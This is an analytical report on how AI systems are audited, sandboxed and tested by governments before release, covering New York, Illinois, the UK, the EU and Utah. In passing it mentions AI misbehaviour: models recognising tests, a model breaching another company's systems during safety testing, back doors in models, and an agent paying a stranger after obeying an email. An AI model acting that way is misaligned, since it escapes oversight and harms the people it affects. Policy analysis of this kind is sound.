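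The formula also works poorly for conversational tools. The law covers software that produces a simplified output, such as a score, a classification or a ranking. If a chatbot interviews applicants and scores them, the auditor can calculate a ratio from the scores, but the ratio wouldn't measure what happened in the conversations. The chatbot might ask women about their plans for children, or wrongly tell a deaf applicant that the employer can't make adjustments. An applicant who gives up halfway through may never get a score, and so would be missing from the calculation.

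An auditor could find these problems by reading transcripts or by posing as applicants with different backgrounds. New York doesn't require these checks, so an employer that pays only for the minimum audit probably won't get them.

### How employers and the city applied the law

For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in October and November 2023, spending up to half an hour on each, as a determined applicant might. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13. Of the 267 employers with openings in New York City at the time, 14 had published an audit. The sample came largely from companies that had hired Cornell University graduates, so it leaned towards professional jobs.

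Wright and colleagues could not conclude that the other employers had broken the law. The law covers only employers that rely on the tool's output alone, give it more weight than any other criterion, or use it to overrule other conclusions. Two companies can therefore use identical software and have different duties, and outsiders can't see how much weight either gives the output. The researchers call this "null compliance", meaning that an outsider can't tell whether a missing audit is a violation. When they asked employers directly, 23 of the 26 that replied said the law didn't apply to them.

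The audits that employers published contained 386 impact ratios, only nine of them below 0.8. These ratios may not be representative, because employers had good reason to keep bad results to themselves. The maximum fine of $1,500 a day comes to $547,500 a year, and a discrimination case can cost much more. In a companion study, auditors reported that some clients had paid for audits of tools covered by the law and then declined to publish the results.

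The law may also have had benefits that don't appear in published audits. One employer told the researchers that it used automated tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York City.

Gerchick and colleagues later collected 116 audits, published in 44 reports up to early November 2024. In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. This may be consistent with the earlier finding, because an audit can contain many ratios and is counted here if any of them is low. 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Under the most extreme assumptions about those applicants, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. That figure falls to 28% if the missing applicants are assumed to have the same demographics as the others.

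Some auditors used test data instead of data from real applicants. The city allows this when there isn't enough historical data, and 16% of the reports relied on it. In some cases, the auditors had generated applicants' scores with a random number function. Random scores will produce similar rates for every large group regardless of how the tool behaves, so the measurements these auditors supplied to meet the legal requirement had nothing to do with the tool.

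The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, then examined how the city had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. DLA Piper reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" in a December 2025 audit. The city's consumer and worker protection department had reviewed 32 published bias audits and identified one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The staff also made test calls to the city's helpline, and 75% never reached the department.

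The misrouted calls matter because the city relied on complaints. Wright and colleagues partly blamed the law, which they say gives the department no power to investigate proactively. The Comptroller put more of the blame on the department, which agreed to most of the recommendations. The department will seek interviews and demonstrations of tools where appropriate, so officials may see a hiring chatbot in use. But Local Law 144 contains no measure of bias that would reveal whether the chatbot treats disabled applicants badly.

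### Auditing frontier developers in Illinois

On 6 July 2026, Illinois became the first state to require large frontier developers to hire independent auditors every year, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The law's size thresholds match California's. It borrows many of its main duties from California and New York, but neither state has an equivalent audit requirement (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). The audits start on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later.

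Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, auditors check "compliance with the requirements of this Section". That section requires a developer to write, publish, implement and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must address ten subjects, including capability thresholds, security, outside assessments and internal deployment. But the developer decides what to promise on each subject, including how capable a model must be before it counts as dangerous.

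The Illinois Act lists the subjects that developers must address but lets them set their own standards. The law firm Akerman describes the audits as a check on whether developers adhere to their stated protocols. Developers must also describe how they incorporate national and international standards, but the Act doesn't name one that they must meet. Auditors must follow generally accepted auditing standards, which govern how they work but not how safe a model must be.

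Some invented cases show where this leaves an auditor.

| What the auditor discovers | Is it a deviation from the audited section? |
|---|---|
| The framework doesn't cover the security of unreleased models | Yes |
| The developer promised monthly hacking tests and skipped one | Yes |
| The threshold for a dangerous model seems far too high | Probably not |
| The developer reported a serious incident a week late | Probably not, because the deadline is in another section |

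In the fourth case, the Act requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and protects employees who raise concerns, but both duties fall outside the section that auditors check. An auditor can still examine the developer's process for responding to incidents, because the framework must describe it.

Within these limits, the audits could be thorough. The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what it publishes. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment can't depend on the result. The auditor must assess the developer's internal controls in detail, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. By contrast, Akerman sees no clear mechanism yet in California and New York for verifying that developers follow their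 frameworks.

The main weakness of auditing a developer against its own promises is that it can make the audit easier by promising less. Suppose one company promises to test its model for hacking ability every month and completes 11 of the 12 tests. Another promises to test "when appropriate" and does so once a year. The first company did far more testing, but its auditor has a missed test to consider, while the second company's auditor may find no deviation at all.

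Penalties strengthen this incentive. An earlier version of the Illinois bill set fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and it counted a developer's failure to follow its own framework as a violation. A lawyer reviewing a draft framework would have good reason to delete any specific promise that the developer might not keep. Publishing the framework creates some pressure to be specific, because customers and journalists can see when it is vague.

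### When a framework omits a capability

The consequences of omitting a capability depend on whether it falls within the Act's definition of catastrophic risk. The definition requires a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commit a cyberattack or certain other crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evade its developer's or user's control.

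If a framework left out biological weapons, the auditor could argue that the developer hadn't described how it identifies catastrophic capabilities. A developer could avoid that criticism by including biological weapons but setting a threshold that no existing model would reach. The auditor could then check that the developer had tested its models against the threshold, but would have little basis in the Act for demanding a lower one.

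A capability outside the definition can be left out of the framework without any violation. Help with hacking is probably the most serious example. If a criminal uses a model to break into a hospital but directs it closely, the model isn't acting without meaningful human oversight, so the attack seems to fall outside the definition however much damage it does. A model that steals $500 from each of three million people may also fall outside it, because the thefts, which total $1.5 billion, may not count as a single incident.

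The auditor could still mention such a capability, because the Act lists what an audit report must include and doesn't forbid additional observations. But the developer is paying for a compliance audit and would have no duty under the Act to respond to those observations.

The framework also applies only to models above the compute threshold, so the audits could miss a highly capable model trained with less compute.

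### Why let companies write the criteria?

A developer can change its framework much faster than a legislature can change a law. If its researchers discover that a model has a dangerous capability nobody anticipated, the company can add a test for it the same week. It is also likely to know about the capability before any legislator does. The Illinois Act requires developers to review their frameworks at least once a year and to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. But Illinois officials don't have to send legislators their first report on the law, with any recommended updates, until January 2029.

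But a company can use the same freedom to weaken its framework. If a model is about to cross a threshold that would delay its release, the developer can raise the threshold and justify the change up to 30 days later. The Act requires the justification but doesn't require anyone to approve the change. An auditor who arrives months later could find that the developer complied with each version of the framework while it was in force. The public can at least compare the versions, which is harder to do with an internal policy.

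New York City's employers can't rewrite their test because they must all use the same formula for the impact ratio. This makes the test harder to manipulate, but the formula doesn't change when employers switch from CV scanners to chatbots.

A legislature could combine the two approaches by setting a short list of capabilities that every developer must test and letting developers add others. Auditors could then record a finding against any developer that dropped a required test. To avoid discouraging additions, the state could waive penalties for the first year after a developer voluntarily adds a test. The list would still become outdated, but it would be better than having no minimum, as long as developers were free to test beyond it.

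### Testing the parts and missing the whole

Auditors may apply good criteria to the wrong object. Most AI products have several components, such as a model, a database, connecting software and people who act on the output. Each component can pass its own test while the assembled system fails.

Applying New York's formula to each tool separately can miss a disparity that builds up across several tools. Suppose an employer uses three tools in sequence to scan CVs, score a test and score a video interview. 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and each tool lets through 50% of the remaining men and 45% of the remaining women. Every tool has an impact ratio of 0.9, which is above the four-fifths mark. After all three, about 125 men and 91 women are left, and the ratio is 0.73. The law requires an audit of each tool, so the employer could publish three good results for a process that fails the four-fifths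 rule. The gaps could also cancel out if different tools favoured different groups, but nobody would know without calculating the combined result.

Other faults arise only in the connections between components. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* describes a hypothetical audit of whether formatting errors enter patients' records as they are transferred to a diagnostic model. The diagnosis could be wrong even if the database is accurate and the model is well tested. With agents, the damage could be greater. Even if a language model follows instructions correctly and a payment program sends money correctly, the combined system will pay a stranger if the model treats the stranger's email as an instruction.

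The review screened 4,259 documents and found 58 about audits that examined how AI systems fit together. It sorts the connections into three groups: between components of one system, between a system and the people or organisation using it, and between separate AI systems. Even among these 58, many documents treated a model's performance as if it were the whole system's. One claimed to audit systems that classify skin cancer but measured only properties of the model, such as the share of cancers it detected. The review also cites earlier research in which more than 57% of measures for responsible AI targeted the model and only 3% targeted the full system.

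Aviation has dealt with this problem for much longer. Aircraft makers must undergo dedicated audits of how parts work together, and the evidence must come from tests at the level where a fault could occur, so a possible fault in the whole aircraft requires a test of the whole aircraft. This approach doesn't always work. The reviewers attribute the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, partly to failures of integration. Boeing had updated the control software without adequate review, and pilots lacked training to counter its errors. Inspecting the software alone would not have revealed the gap in training.

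Auditing components still has practical advantages. A developer may supply the same model to thousands of businesses, and no auditor could test it in every product. A test of the model can benefit all of those businesses, and a fault is easier to trace in one component than in a whole system. The businesses that assemble the products would then have to test the connections between components themselves.

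They often lack the access to do so. Only about a quarter of the documents in the review discussed explicit involvement by outside suppliers. When an audit covered a general-purpose model inside another company's product, the developer usually assessed the model and the other company assessed its use. The two companies rarely worked together to trace faults between the model and its use.

The Illinois audits will leave this division in place. They cover how a developer manages its frontier models, and the Act excludes harm from a model combined with other software unless the model materially contributed to the harm. A business that builds an agent from such a model has no audit duty under the Act unless it is itself a large frontier developer. If the agent pays a stranger, the developer's auditor may have correctly reported that the developer followed its framework, while the agent itself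 may never have been audited.

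## Limiting what sandboxes and pilots test

A company that builds an AI agent may not have to get it audited, but the company can ask a regulator to supervise a trial in a sandbox. Officials then see the product before many people use it and before anyone has settled the rules for it. But each of three decisions limits what the regulator can learn: whether the company applies, whether the regulator accepts the application, and what the two agree to test.

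### Who applies and who gets in

The ICO began piloting its Regulatory Sandbox in 2019 with ten organisations. According to Wedlake Bell's *The Regulatory Sandbox*, they had to show that they used personal information innovatively, that their product benefited the public and that the work raised difficult data protection questions. The ICO scores public benefit by how many people would gain and how much. It also rejects projects that need more resources than it has.

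These conditions are reasonable for a free service, but they favour some products over others. A tool that helps charities find people in need would score well. The ICO may have more reason to examine a tool that tracks employees' moods, but the tool's maker would struggle to show a public benefit and has little reason to invite scrutiny.

The ICO's *Innovation opportunities* invites developers of agentic AI to the sandbox and says the ICO will focus on the most innovative proposals. The ICO would welcome agents that compare websites' privacy policies with a user's preferences, agents that help public bodies answer information requests, and methods for testing whether an agent complies with data protection law. These testing methods could be valuable to auditors. But the ICO would learn little about agents that shop or handle complaints if its sandbox were full of privacy assistants.

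The FCA's AI Live Testing takes products that are closer to launch. According to A&O Shearman's *UK FCA second cohort of AI live testing applications now open* (2026), the programme is voluntary and open to firms that are active in UK financial markets and have an AI proof of concept, and the FCA selects competitively among them. Firms that are still experimenting can apply to the separate Supercharged Sandbox.

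In April 2026, the FCA announced the second cohort for its AI Live Testing programme. The eight firms include Barclays, Experian, UBS and Scottish Widows, part of Lloyds Banking Group, according to Jones's *FCA chooses next cohort of firms for live AI testing* (2026). They are testing AI that supports investment decisions, provides insights into credit scores, detects money laundering and checks customers' identity. *FCA selects second cohort for AI Live Testing programme* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that some of the systems use agents. The FCA therefore admitted agents to live tests in the same month that the American bank regulators left agents out of their guidance on model risk.

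Eight firms is a small group for finding unusual behaviour. In the Bank of England's 2026 survey, about two firms in 100 gave agents a high degree of autonomy. At that rate, a random draw of eight firms would have only about a 15% chance of including at least one such firm. The FCA's firms volunteered, which could bias the group either way. Firms proud of an ambitious agent may be keen to apply, while those that doubt whether their agent is lawful may stay away.

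### Agreeing on a plan

Once the ICO accepts an organisation, the two agree on objectives and tasks. They do this within four weeks of their first meeting, according to the ICO's *What will happen if our application to the Sandbox is successful*. Either side may withdraw, for example if they can't agree on a feasible plan. The ICO has no test environment, so the product runs on the participant's systems. At the FCA, applicants prepare documents on the model, its risks, human oversight and the firm's controls, according to *Live Updates*, a regulatory news tracker.

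A test plan keeps a sandbox trial manageable, but it can cover only uses that somebody has thought of. Suppose a bank enters a sandbox with an AI agent that checks identity documents, and the plan is to measure how often the agent accepts a forgery. The bank later lets the same agent close suspicious accounts. The forgery test provides no evidence about wrongful closures, and the regulator may not hear of the new use unless the plan requires the bank to report it.

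Trials are also short compared with a product's life. The ICO offers stays of up to 12 months, according to its *Early exit strategy*, and the FCA's second cohort runs from April to the end of 2026. A supplier could replace the underlying model soon after either trial ends.

### Relaxing the rules

Data protection law still applies to participants in the ICO's sandbox. When the ICO opened the sandbox, it offered them a statement that it would not take immediate enforcement action over inadvertent breaches during development, according to Inside Global Tech's *ICO Opens Beta Phase of Privacy Regulatory Sandbox* (2019). They must still report serious data breaches within 72 hours. Article 57 of the EU's AI Act goes somewhat further by barring authorities from fining a participant for infringing the Act if the participant keeps to the sandbox plan and follows their guidance in good faith. The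 participant remains liable for any damage it causes.

Utah can set a state rule aside for one company, which changes who applies to its sandbox. Even a company that dislikes supervision may want permission to sell something it otherwise couldn't, whereas the ICO's sandbox mainly offers advice. But Utah's sandbox is open only to AI products that run into a state rule, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The maker of a health chatbot that breaks no state rule has no reason to apply, however many people follow its advice.

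### What the regulator publishes

At the end of a trial, the ICO writes an exit report on the process and the main activities. It may add a "statement of regulatory comfort", saying that the information the company supplied gave no indication that the product would break data protection law. The statement's reliability depends on that information. The ICO's *Sandbox terms and conditions* also warn that advice doesn't amount to approval.

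Under Article 57 of the EU's AI Act, a company can use the exit report from a sandbox to help show that it complies with the Act, but authorities may publish the report only if the company agrees. This favours the publication of good results, because a company with embarrassing ones can refuse. National authorities must, however, publish annual reports or summaries of them, which cover incidents and lessons as well as good practice.

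| | ICO Regulatory Sandbox | FCA AI Live Testing | EU sandboxes under Article 57 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can enter | Organisations with innovative products that benefit the public | Financial firms with an AI proof of concept | Companies developing AI systems |
| AI agents | Invited | In the second cohort | No exclusion by name |
| Length | Up to 12 months | April to end of 2026 for the second cohort | Set in each plan |
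| What outsiders can read | Reports on participants | Evaluation due in early 2027 | Annual reports, and exit reports if both sides agree |

The FCA (2026) also promised a report on good and poor practice in financial firms' use of AI by the end of 2026. The report may be more useful to other firms than eight separate accounts, since it should cover what to avoid. But if it doesn't identify which practices came from live tests, readers won't be able to tell how much the tests contributed.

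### Europe's late start

The AI Act originally required every member state to have at least one sandbox running by 2 August 2026. A year before that deadline, only Spain had one, according to Shaping Tomorrow's *The Empty Sandbox* (2026), which cites the European Parliament's research service. Five others were setting one up, four had said they intended to, and sixteen had communicated no plans. Spain's sandbox has hosted 12 high-risk systems.

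In summer 2026 the EU postponed the deadline to 2 August 2027 through the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act. CADE Project's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* reports that the package also lets the EU's AI Office set up its own sandbox, with priority for start-ups and other smaller companies. Many of these companies fall below the thresholds in frontier AI laws, so a sandbox may be the only place where an AI regulator examines their products closely.

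Who supervises a sandbox also affects what it examines. According to Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus changes to the AI Act*, the EU's data protection bodies asked that national privacy authorities be directly involved in supervising data processing in EU-level sandboxes. Without them, a company could leave the sandbox with good evidence that its system complies with the AI Act and still not know whether it was allowed to use the data.

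### Utah's acne pilot

Utah's AI policy office works with the agency that regulates a profession to relax a state rule for a specific company. The Utah Legislature (2024) let the office choose which AI applications and risks to study. In autumn 2026, Nolla Health began using AI in Utah to diagnose acne and issue first prescriptions for it. The office's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) limits the regulatory relief to the services in Nolla's proposal and lasts 12 months. All parties must sign any change to the proposal.

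The system can prescribe only low-risk topical treatments, such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. It must block or refer patients who are under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who have severe acne. It uses photographs of the face and structured clinical data to select a treatment plan, and can select only from plans approved in advance.

Supervision loosens in stages, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before it goes out. In the second stage, which covers 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions by itself and a physician checks them daily after they go out. After that, physicians review a weekly sample.

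The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy describes the stages differently, with two independent physicians approving every prescription at first. Nolla can apply to move on only if physicians agree with the AI in at least 95% of cases and the system never misses a "hard stop", a case in which it should have refused to prescribe. Reviews then become weekly, and later monthly, covering at least 10% of prescriptions. Under these rules, a company may have to wait until it has the evidence to advance, whereas it would need only more patients if the stages depended on patient numbers.

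The Utah office is generally less willing to test a use when a wrong answer could cause greater and less reversible harm. This protects patients, since a badly chosen heart drug can be fatal, while patients can usually stop using a badly chosen cream without lasting harm. It also means that Utah will gather less evidence about the uses that worry people more.

### What 500 patients can reveal

The acne pilot is well designed to find common mistakes. If the AI independently makes a serious mistake with probability *p* for each patient, and physicians recognise every mistake they review, the chance of finding at least one among *n* patients is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

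| Patients affected by a serious mistake | Chance of finding one among 100 patients | Chance of finding one among 500 patients |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 99% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 100 | 63% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 39% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 5% |

Once physicians review only a sample, rare mistakes become harder to find. They would have to review about 3,000 patients for a 95% chance of finding a mistake that affects one patient in 1,000. With a 10% sample, the AI would have to treat about 30,000 patients, which seems unlikely for mild acne in one state in one year. Reports of harm partly make up for this. Participants must tell the state about a severe adverse event within 24 hours, and physicians then go back to reviewing every prescription.

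The calculation also uses a generous estimate of how well reviewers catch errors. A physician who sees only the photographs and answers that the AI used may miss the same things it does, such as a pregnancy the patient didn't mention or a different skin disease that looks like acne. Nolla says clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its system's recommendations in real cases. That is encouraging, but clinicians can agree with a wrong diagnosis, and the figure doesn't measure how serious the disagreements were.

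A review of prescriptions also misses effects that appear late or only across many patients. Acne treatments usually take weeks to work, so a physician who checks a prescription the next day can't know whether it helped. Heavy use of the antibiotic clindamycin can encourage resistant bacteria, which a reviewer couldn't detect from any single patient's record.

Utah's pilot can't provide evidence about the patients and drugs it excludes. A thousand good acne prescriptions would show that the system can follow a narrow protocol with adults who have mild disease, but they would be weak evidence for letting a less constrained system prescribe pills. Utah also can't waive federal law. The law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that the pilot raises the question of whether the software is a medical device that needs federal review.

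### What changed as a result

Utah's earlier pilot with the company Doctronic provides the best record of a regulator learning from a trial. Doctronic's AI renews existing prescriptions for 192 drugs for chronic conditions, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* records that, after about three months, the state had received two monthly reports and knew of no serious safety incidents. Outside testers who tried to attack the system had found potential vulnerabilities, but the office judged that safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely.

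The office and Doctronic had also agreed to collect less data at first, starting with basic safety measures and leaving economic and health outcomes, including effects on particular groups of patients, for later. As a result, the office had no robust evidence of benefit. Starting with safety makes sense, but if the later data never arrive, Utah could end the trial without knowing whether patients were better off.

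In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in a letter that it had learned of the agreement only after the state signed it. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter, according to Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). The board now has a working group that sees proposals before approval. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the board, lists further changes to the pilot, including outside validation of the data Doctronic reports.

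The state also removed two drugs, butalbital and flecainide, and changed when supervision could loosen from after 250 prescriptions in total to after 250 in each group of drugs. Suppose there are ten equally common groups, and the AI makes a serious mistake in one of every 50 renewals in one group. Under the old rule, physicians would have reviewed about 25 renewals in that group and had a 40% chance of finding a mistake. Under the new rule, they would review 250 and have a chance of over 99%.

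*AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (Bressman, 2026) criticises an approach in which companies define their own benchmarks, persuade regulators to accept them, and deploy on a promise to study performance later. The office replies that companies can only propose benchmarks, which it and the relevant agency must approve. This answers part of the objection, but Utah did let patients use Doctronic's system before the state had good evidence of benefit. A licensed practitioner still had to authorise every renewal in this phase, which reduced the risk.

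There is much less evidence that sandboxes have changed general rules or later audits. Utah's office reports to the Legislature every year and can recommend new laws. It lists five laws it has supported since 2024, including one on mental health chatbots, but doesn't credit any of them to a pilot's results. The FCA expects live testing to inform its future approach to AI, but its evaluation isn't due until 2027. The ICO published a review of its sandbox's trial phase, but it isn't clear how a discovery in the sandbox would lead to a compulsory audit, since those usually start from complaints or investigations.

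### New technology in modest uses

Sandboxes let regulators see new technology early, as their supporters say. Bressman wrote in April 2026 that the US Food and Drug Administration had not yet authorised any generative AI model, and by then Utah was already receiving data on an AI that renewed prescriptions. Regulators can also learn from applications, even those they reject. Utah has asked its medical board to help evaluate about 40 proposals, and applications to the FCA's main sandbox and a related service rose by 49% in a year. A regulator could publish an anonymous summary of what companies had asked to do and which rules they said were in the way, which would give everyone an early view of the market at little cost.

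Critics are also right that participants tend to be cooperative and their products modest. Nolla's AI prescribes acne creams, and the FCA's second cohort includes some of the best-known financial companies. Regulators and companies have good reasons to try new technology first where little can go wrong. A good result is therefore weak evidence about companies that stayed away, or about the same technology in riskier uses.

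A regulator can still use what it learns from volunteers. If the FCA and its eight firms find a good way to test whether an agent stays within its authority, the FCA could run the same test at firms that never applied, starting with the few that give their agents the most autonomy.

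## Government testing of frontier models before release

Sandboxes mostly attract modest products, but a few developers let governments test their most capable models, often before public release. The best-known testers are the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). They look for a few severe dangers and depend on developers for access. In June 2026 the White House ordered a separate framework for reviewing models before release. It has since completed the framework but not published it.

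### What the institutes test

Both bodies were called AI safety institutes until 2025. In a letter to a parliamentary committee that February, Kyle (2025), then the UK's technology secretary, explained that the British institute's new name reflected its focus on risks with security implications. He listed chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and announced a team on criminal misuse that would work with the Home Office. He also wanted the institute to consider dangers that models pose without anyone misusing them, which testers usually call autonomy or loss of control.

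The institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle left those subjects to other programmes in his department, including the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports work on reducing discrimination by AI.

People disagreed about how much this changed. The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, insisted that it had focused on security from the start, according to Fortune (2025). If he was right, the announcement mainly put an existing exclusion in writing. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reports that Kyle also said the work wouldn't change, but that experts objected, including Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI's effects on society.

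The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) gave the American body its new name, CAISI, and a new mandate in June 2025. CAISI makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified tests of capabilities that may threaten national security. It concentrates on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also examines foreign models for back doors and other hidden malicious behaviour. The mandate doesn't mention bias or autonomy. CAISI could still test for autonomy, because the listed risks are only examples, but it is hard to call a danger demonstrable when nobody has observed it yet.

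### The case for testing only severe risks

Kyle argued that the AI capabilities most relevant to national security had clearly increased over the previous 18 months, and that policymakers needed scientific evidence about the most serious risks. An institute that also tested for bias, political slant and bad medical advice would have fewer specialists for each subject.

Governments are also unusually well placed to test for severe risks because they employ people with classified knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks, whom private auditors can't hire or consult. Testing before release is especially valuable for these risks because the harm is often irreversible. Nobody can take back instructions for making a pathogen once a model has produced them for a user, whereas a company can correct a biased recruitment tool and compensate the applicants.

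Bias also depends heavily on how a business uses a model. The same model may rank applicants for one employer and draft adverts for another, and a test before release can't show how either will use it. This is a good reason to leave bias to the regulators that oversee particular uses, if they examine those uses. But the ICO left generative AI out of its recruitment audits, and the Fairness Innovation Challenge isn't designed to test each new frontier model. A model could therefore go from the institute's tests into a British recruitment tool without any public body checking it for bias.

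### Access by consent

Neither institute can compel a developer to hand over a model. According to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*, CAISI's predecessor announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, and CAISI later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. The new agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI date from May 2026.

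*CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement from CAISI's parent agency, NIST, reports more than 40 completed evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models. The figure appears to combine tests before and after release, and it doesn't show how many models developers chose not to submit.

Developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with reduced safeguards or none. This helps testers because a model that refuses to write an attack may still be able to write one, and a user might later find a way around the refusal. Testing these versions measures what the model can do, but not how well the public product's safeguards prevent misuse. To measure both, testers also need access to the released safeguards and time for a second round of testing.

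CAISI's agreements also allow tests in classified environments. Officials can use attack methods and weapons data there that they would never show a company, but they can publish very little about what they find.

The public now learns less about CAISI's other work too. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2026, citing unnamed sources, that officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while they implemented a new executive order (summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*). Axios' *AI+ Government* adds that CAISI had to take down its May announcement shortly after posting it. CAISI's director, Chris Fall, resigned in July, three months after his appointment (Axios' *Scoop*, 2026), and the head of NIST took over as acting director.

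### The UK institute's test of Claude Mythos Preview

The British institute has continued to publish results, including those it released in April 2026 for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had announced the model days earlier and offered it only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. It is unclear how long the institute had access to the model before the announcement.

The testers set two kinds of task. In the first, the model had to break into a small piece of software and find a hidden string of text. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts at the hardest of these tasks, which were meant for experts.

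The second kind of test was closer to a real attack. The institute built a simulated company network that an attacker takes over in 32 steps, starting with reconnaissance. It estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish. Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in three of its ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview didn't complete a second simulation, which involved industrial control systems.

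The institute acknowledged that its simulated network had no security staff or defensive software, and that setting off alarms did not count against the model. The results are therefore evidence that the model could take over a weakly defended network, but not that it could defeat a bank's security team. They also cover only cyberattacks.

Ten attempts is also a small sample. If the attempts were independent, three successes are consistent with a true success rate anywhere between about 7% and 65%. This result shows that the capability exists, which was probably the most important thing to establish, but the range is too wide to compare two strong models with confidence.

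### Why a result may not last

Like the ICO's "snapshot in time", a test covers one version of a model under one set of conditions. Developers often continue training a model after handing it to testers, and they release successors quickly. By mid-June 2026, Anthropic had Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on the market. The April results gave some indication of what those models could do, but a new test was needed to establish it.

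Tools can change a model's test results without further training. A model that can only answer questions may describe an attack correctly but be unable to carry it out. The same model may be able to carry it out if a customer connects it to a browser, a terminal and a program that keeps notes between steps. Testers try to allow for this by supplying their own tools, but they can't anticipate every tool that users will build over the following year, and they may have little time. METR said it ran its April 2025 test of OpenAI's o3 in a relatively short time with simple supporting software, and warned that more effort would probably have produced higher scores.

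Test results also depend on how many tokens the model can use. The institute let Mythos Preview use up to 100 million tokens per attempt and expected it to do better with more. An attacker can also try repeatedly. At a success rate of 30%, five independent attempts give an 83% chance of at least one complete takeover.

Extra attempts matter even more for rare successes. Suppose a model can complete an attack once in every 100 attempts. A tester who makes ten attempts has only about a 10% chance of seeing it succeed, and will probably report that the model can't do it. A criminal who makes 300 attempts has a 95% chance. Success is therefore strong evidence that the capability exists, but failure is only weak evidence that it doesn't, especially if the testers had a small budget. A report of failure is much more useful if it gives the number of attempts and the budget for each.

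Models also increasingly recognise tests, which weakens any inference from their behaviour in a test to their behaviour in use.

Repeating the tests after every important change would solve part of the problem. But "important" is hard to define in advance, since a minor update may matter more than expected, and two institutes with limited staff can't repeat a full set of tests every few weeks. They could rerun a short set on each new version, which the developer would have to tell them about, and run the full set only if the score changed a lot.

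### Use inside the company before any test

Even a test before release may come after months of internal deployment, when the developer uses the model within the company. The dates below are invented.

| Day | What happens | Has a government tested this version? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Staff start using the model for coding and research | No |
| 61 | The developer gives a government tester access | The test begins |
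| 91 | Selected partners receive the model | Yes |
| 121 | The public receives a version with more training | Only if the tester repeats the work |
| 181 | The developer lets the model send emails and payments | Not with these tools |

When the tester starts, 60 days before the public release, the model has already worked inside the company for 60 days. During that time it could have written faulty code for the developer's own security systems or reached computers outside the company. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that Meta became the third major AI developer, after Anthropic and OpenAI, to disclose that one of its models had breached another company's systems during safety testing. A model that OpenAI used only internally was also involved in the Hugging Face incident.

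Developers have to run a model to find out what it does, so their first experiments must come before any outside test. That doesn't require hundreds of employees to use the model for routine work before an outsider has seen it. A developer could invite testers before expanding internal use, or let evaluators work inside the company throughout. CAISI's tests of unreleased models show that voluntary agreements can cover this period. But as long as access depends on consent, the developer chooses when the tests start, and most agreements and laws treat public release as the important date.

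### The American framework of June 2026

President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* on 2 June 2026. It required officials to complete two tasks within 60 days.

The first was to develop a classified process for measuring models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". After consulting other officials, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive networks, decides which models reach that level. If coverage depends only on cyber capability, a model that is unusually good at biology but mediocre at hacking could fall outside the framework.

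The second task was to design a voluntary framework with developers. A developer can ask the government whether a model under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days and help them choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, to receive the model early and strengthen their defences.

The order sets the window at up to 30 days before the developer plans to release the model to other trusted partners, though accounts often describe it as 30 days before public release. The public may get the model later, possibly in a changed version. The order sets no minimum, so a three-day review would satisfy it.

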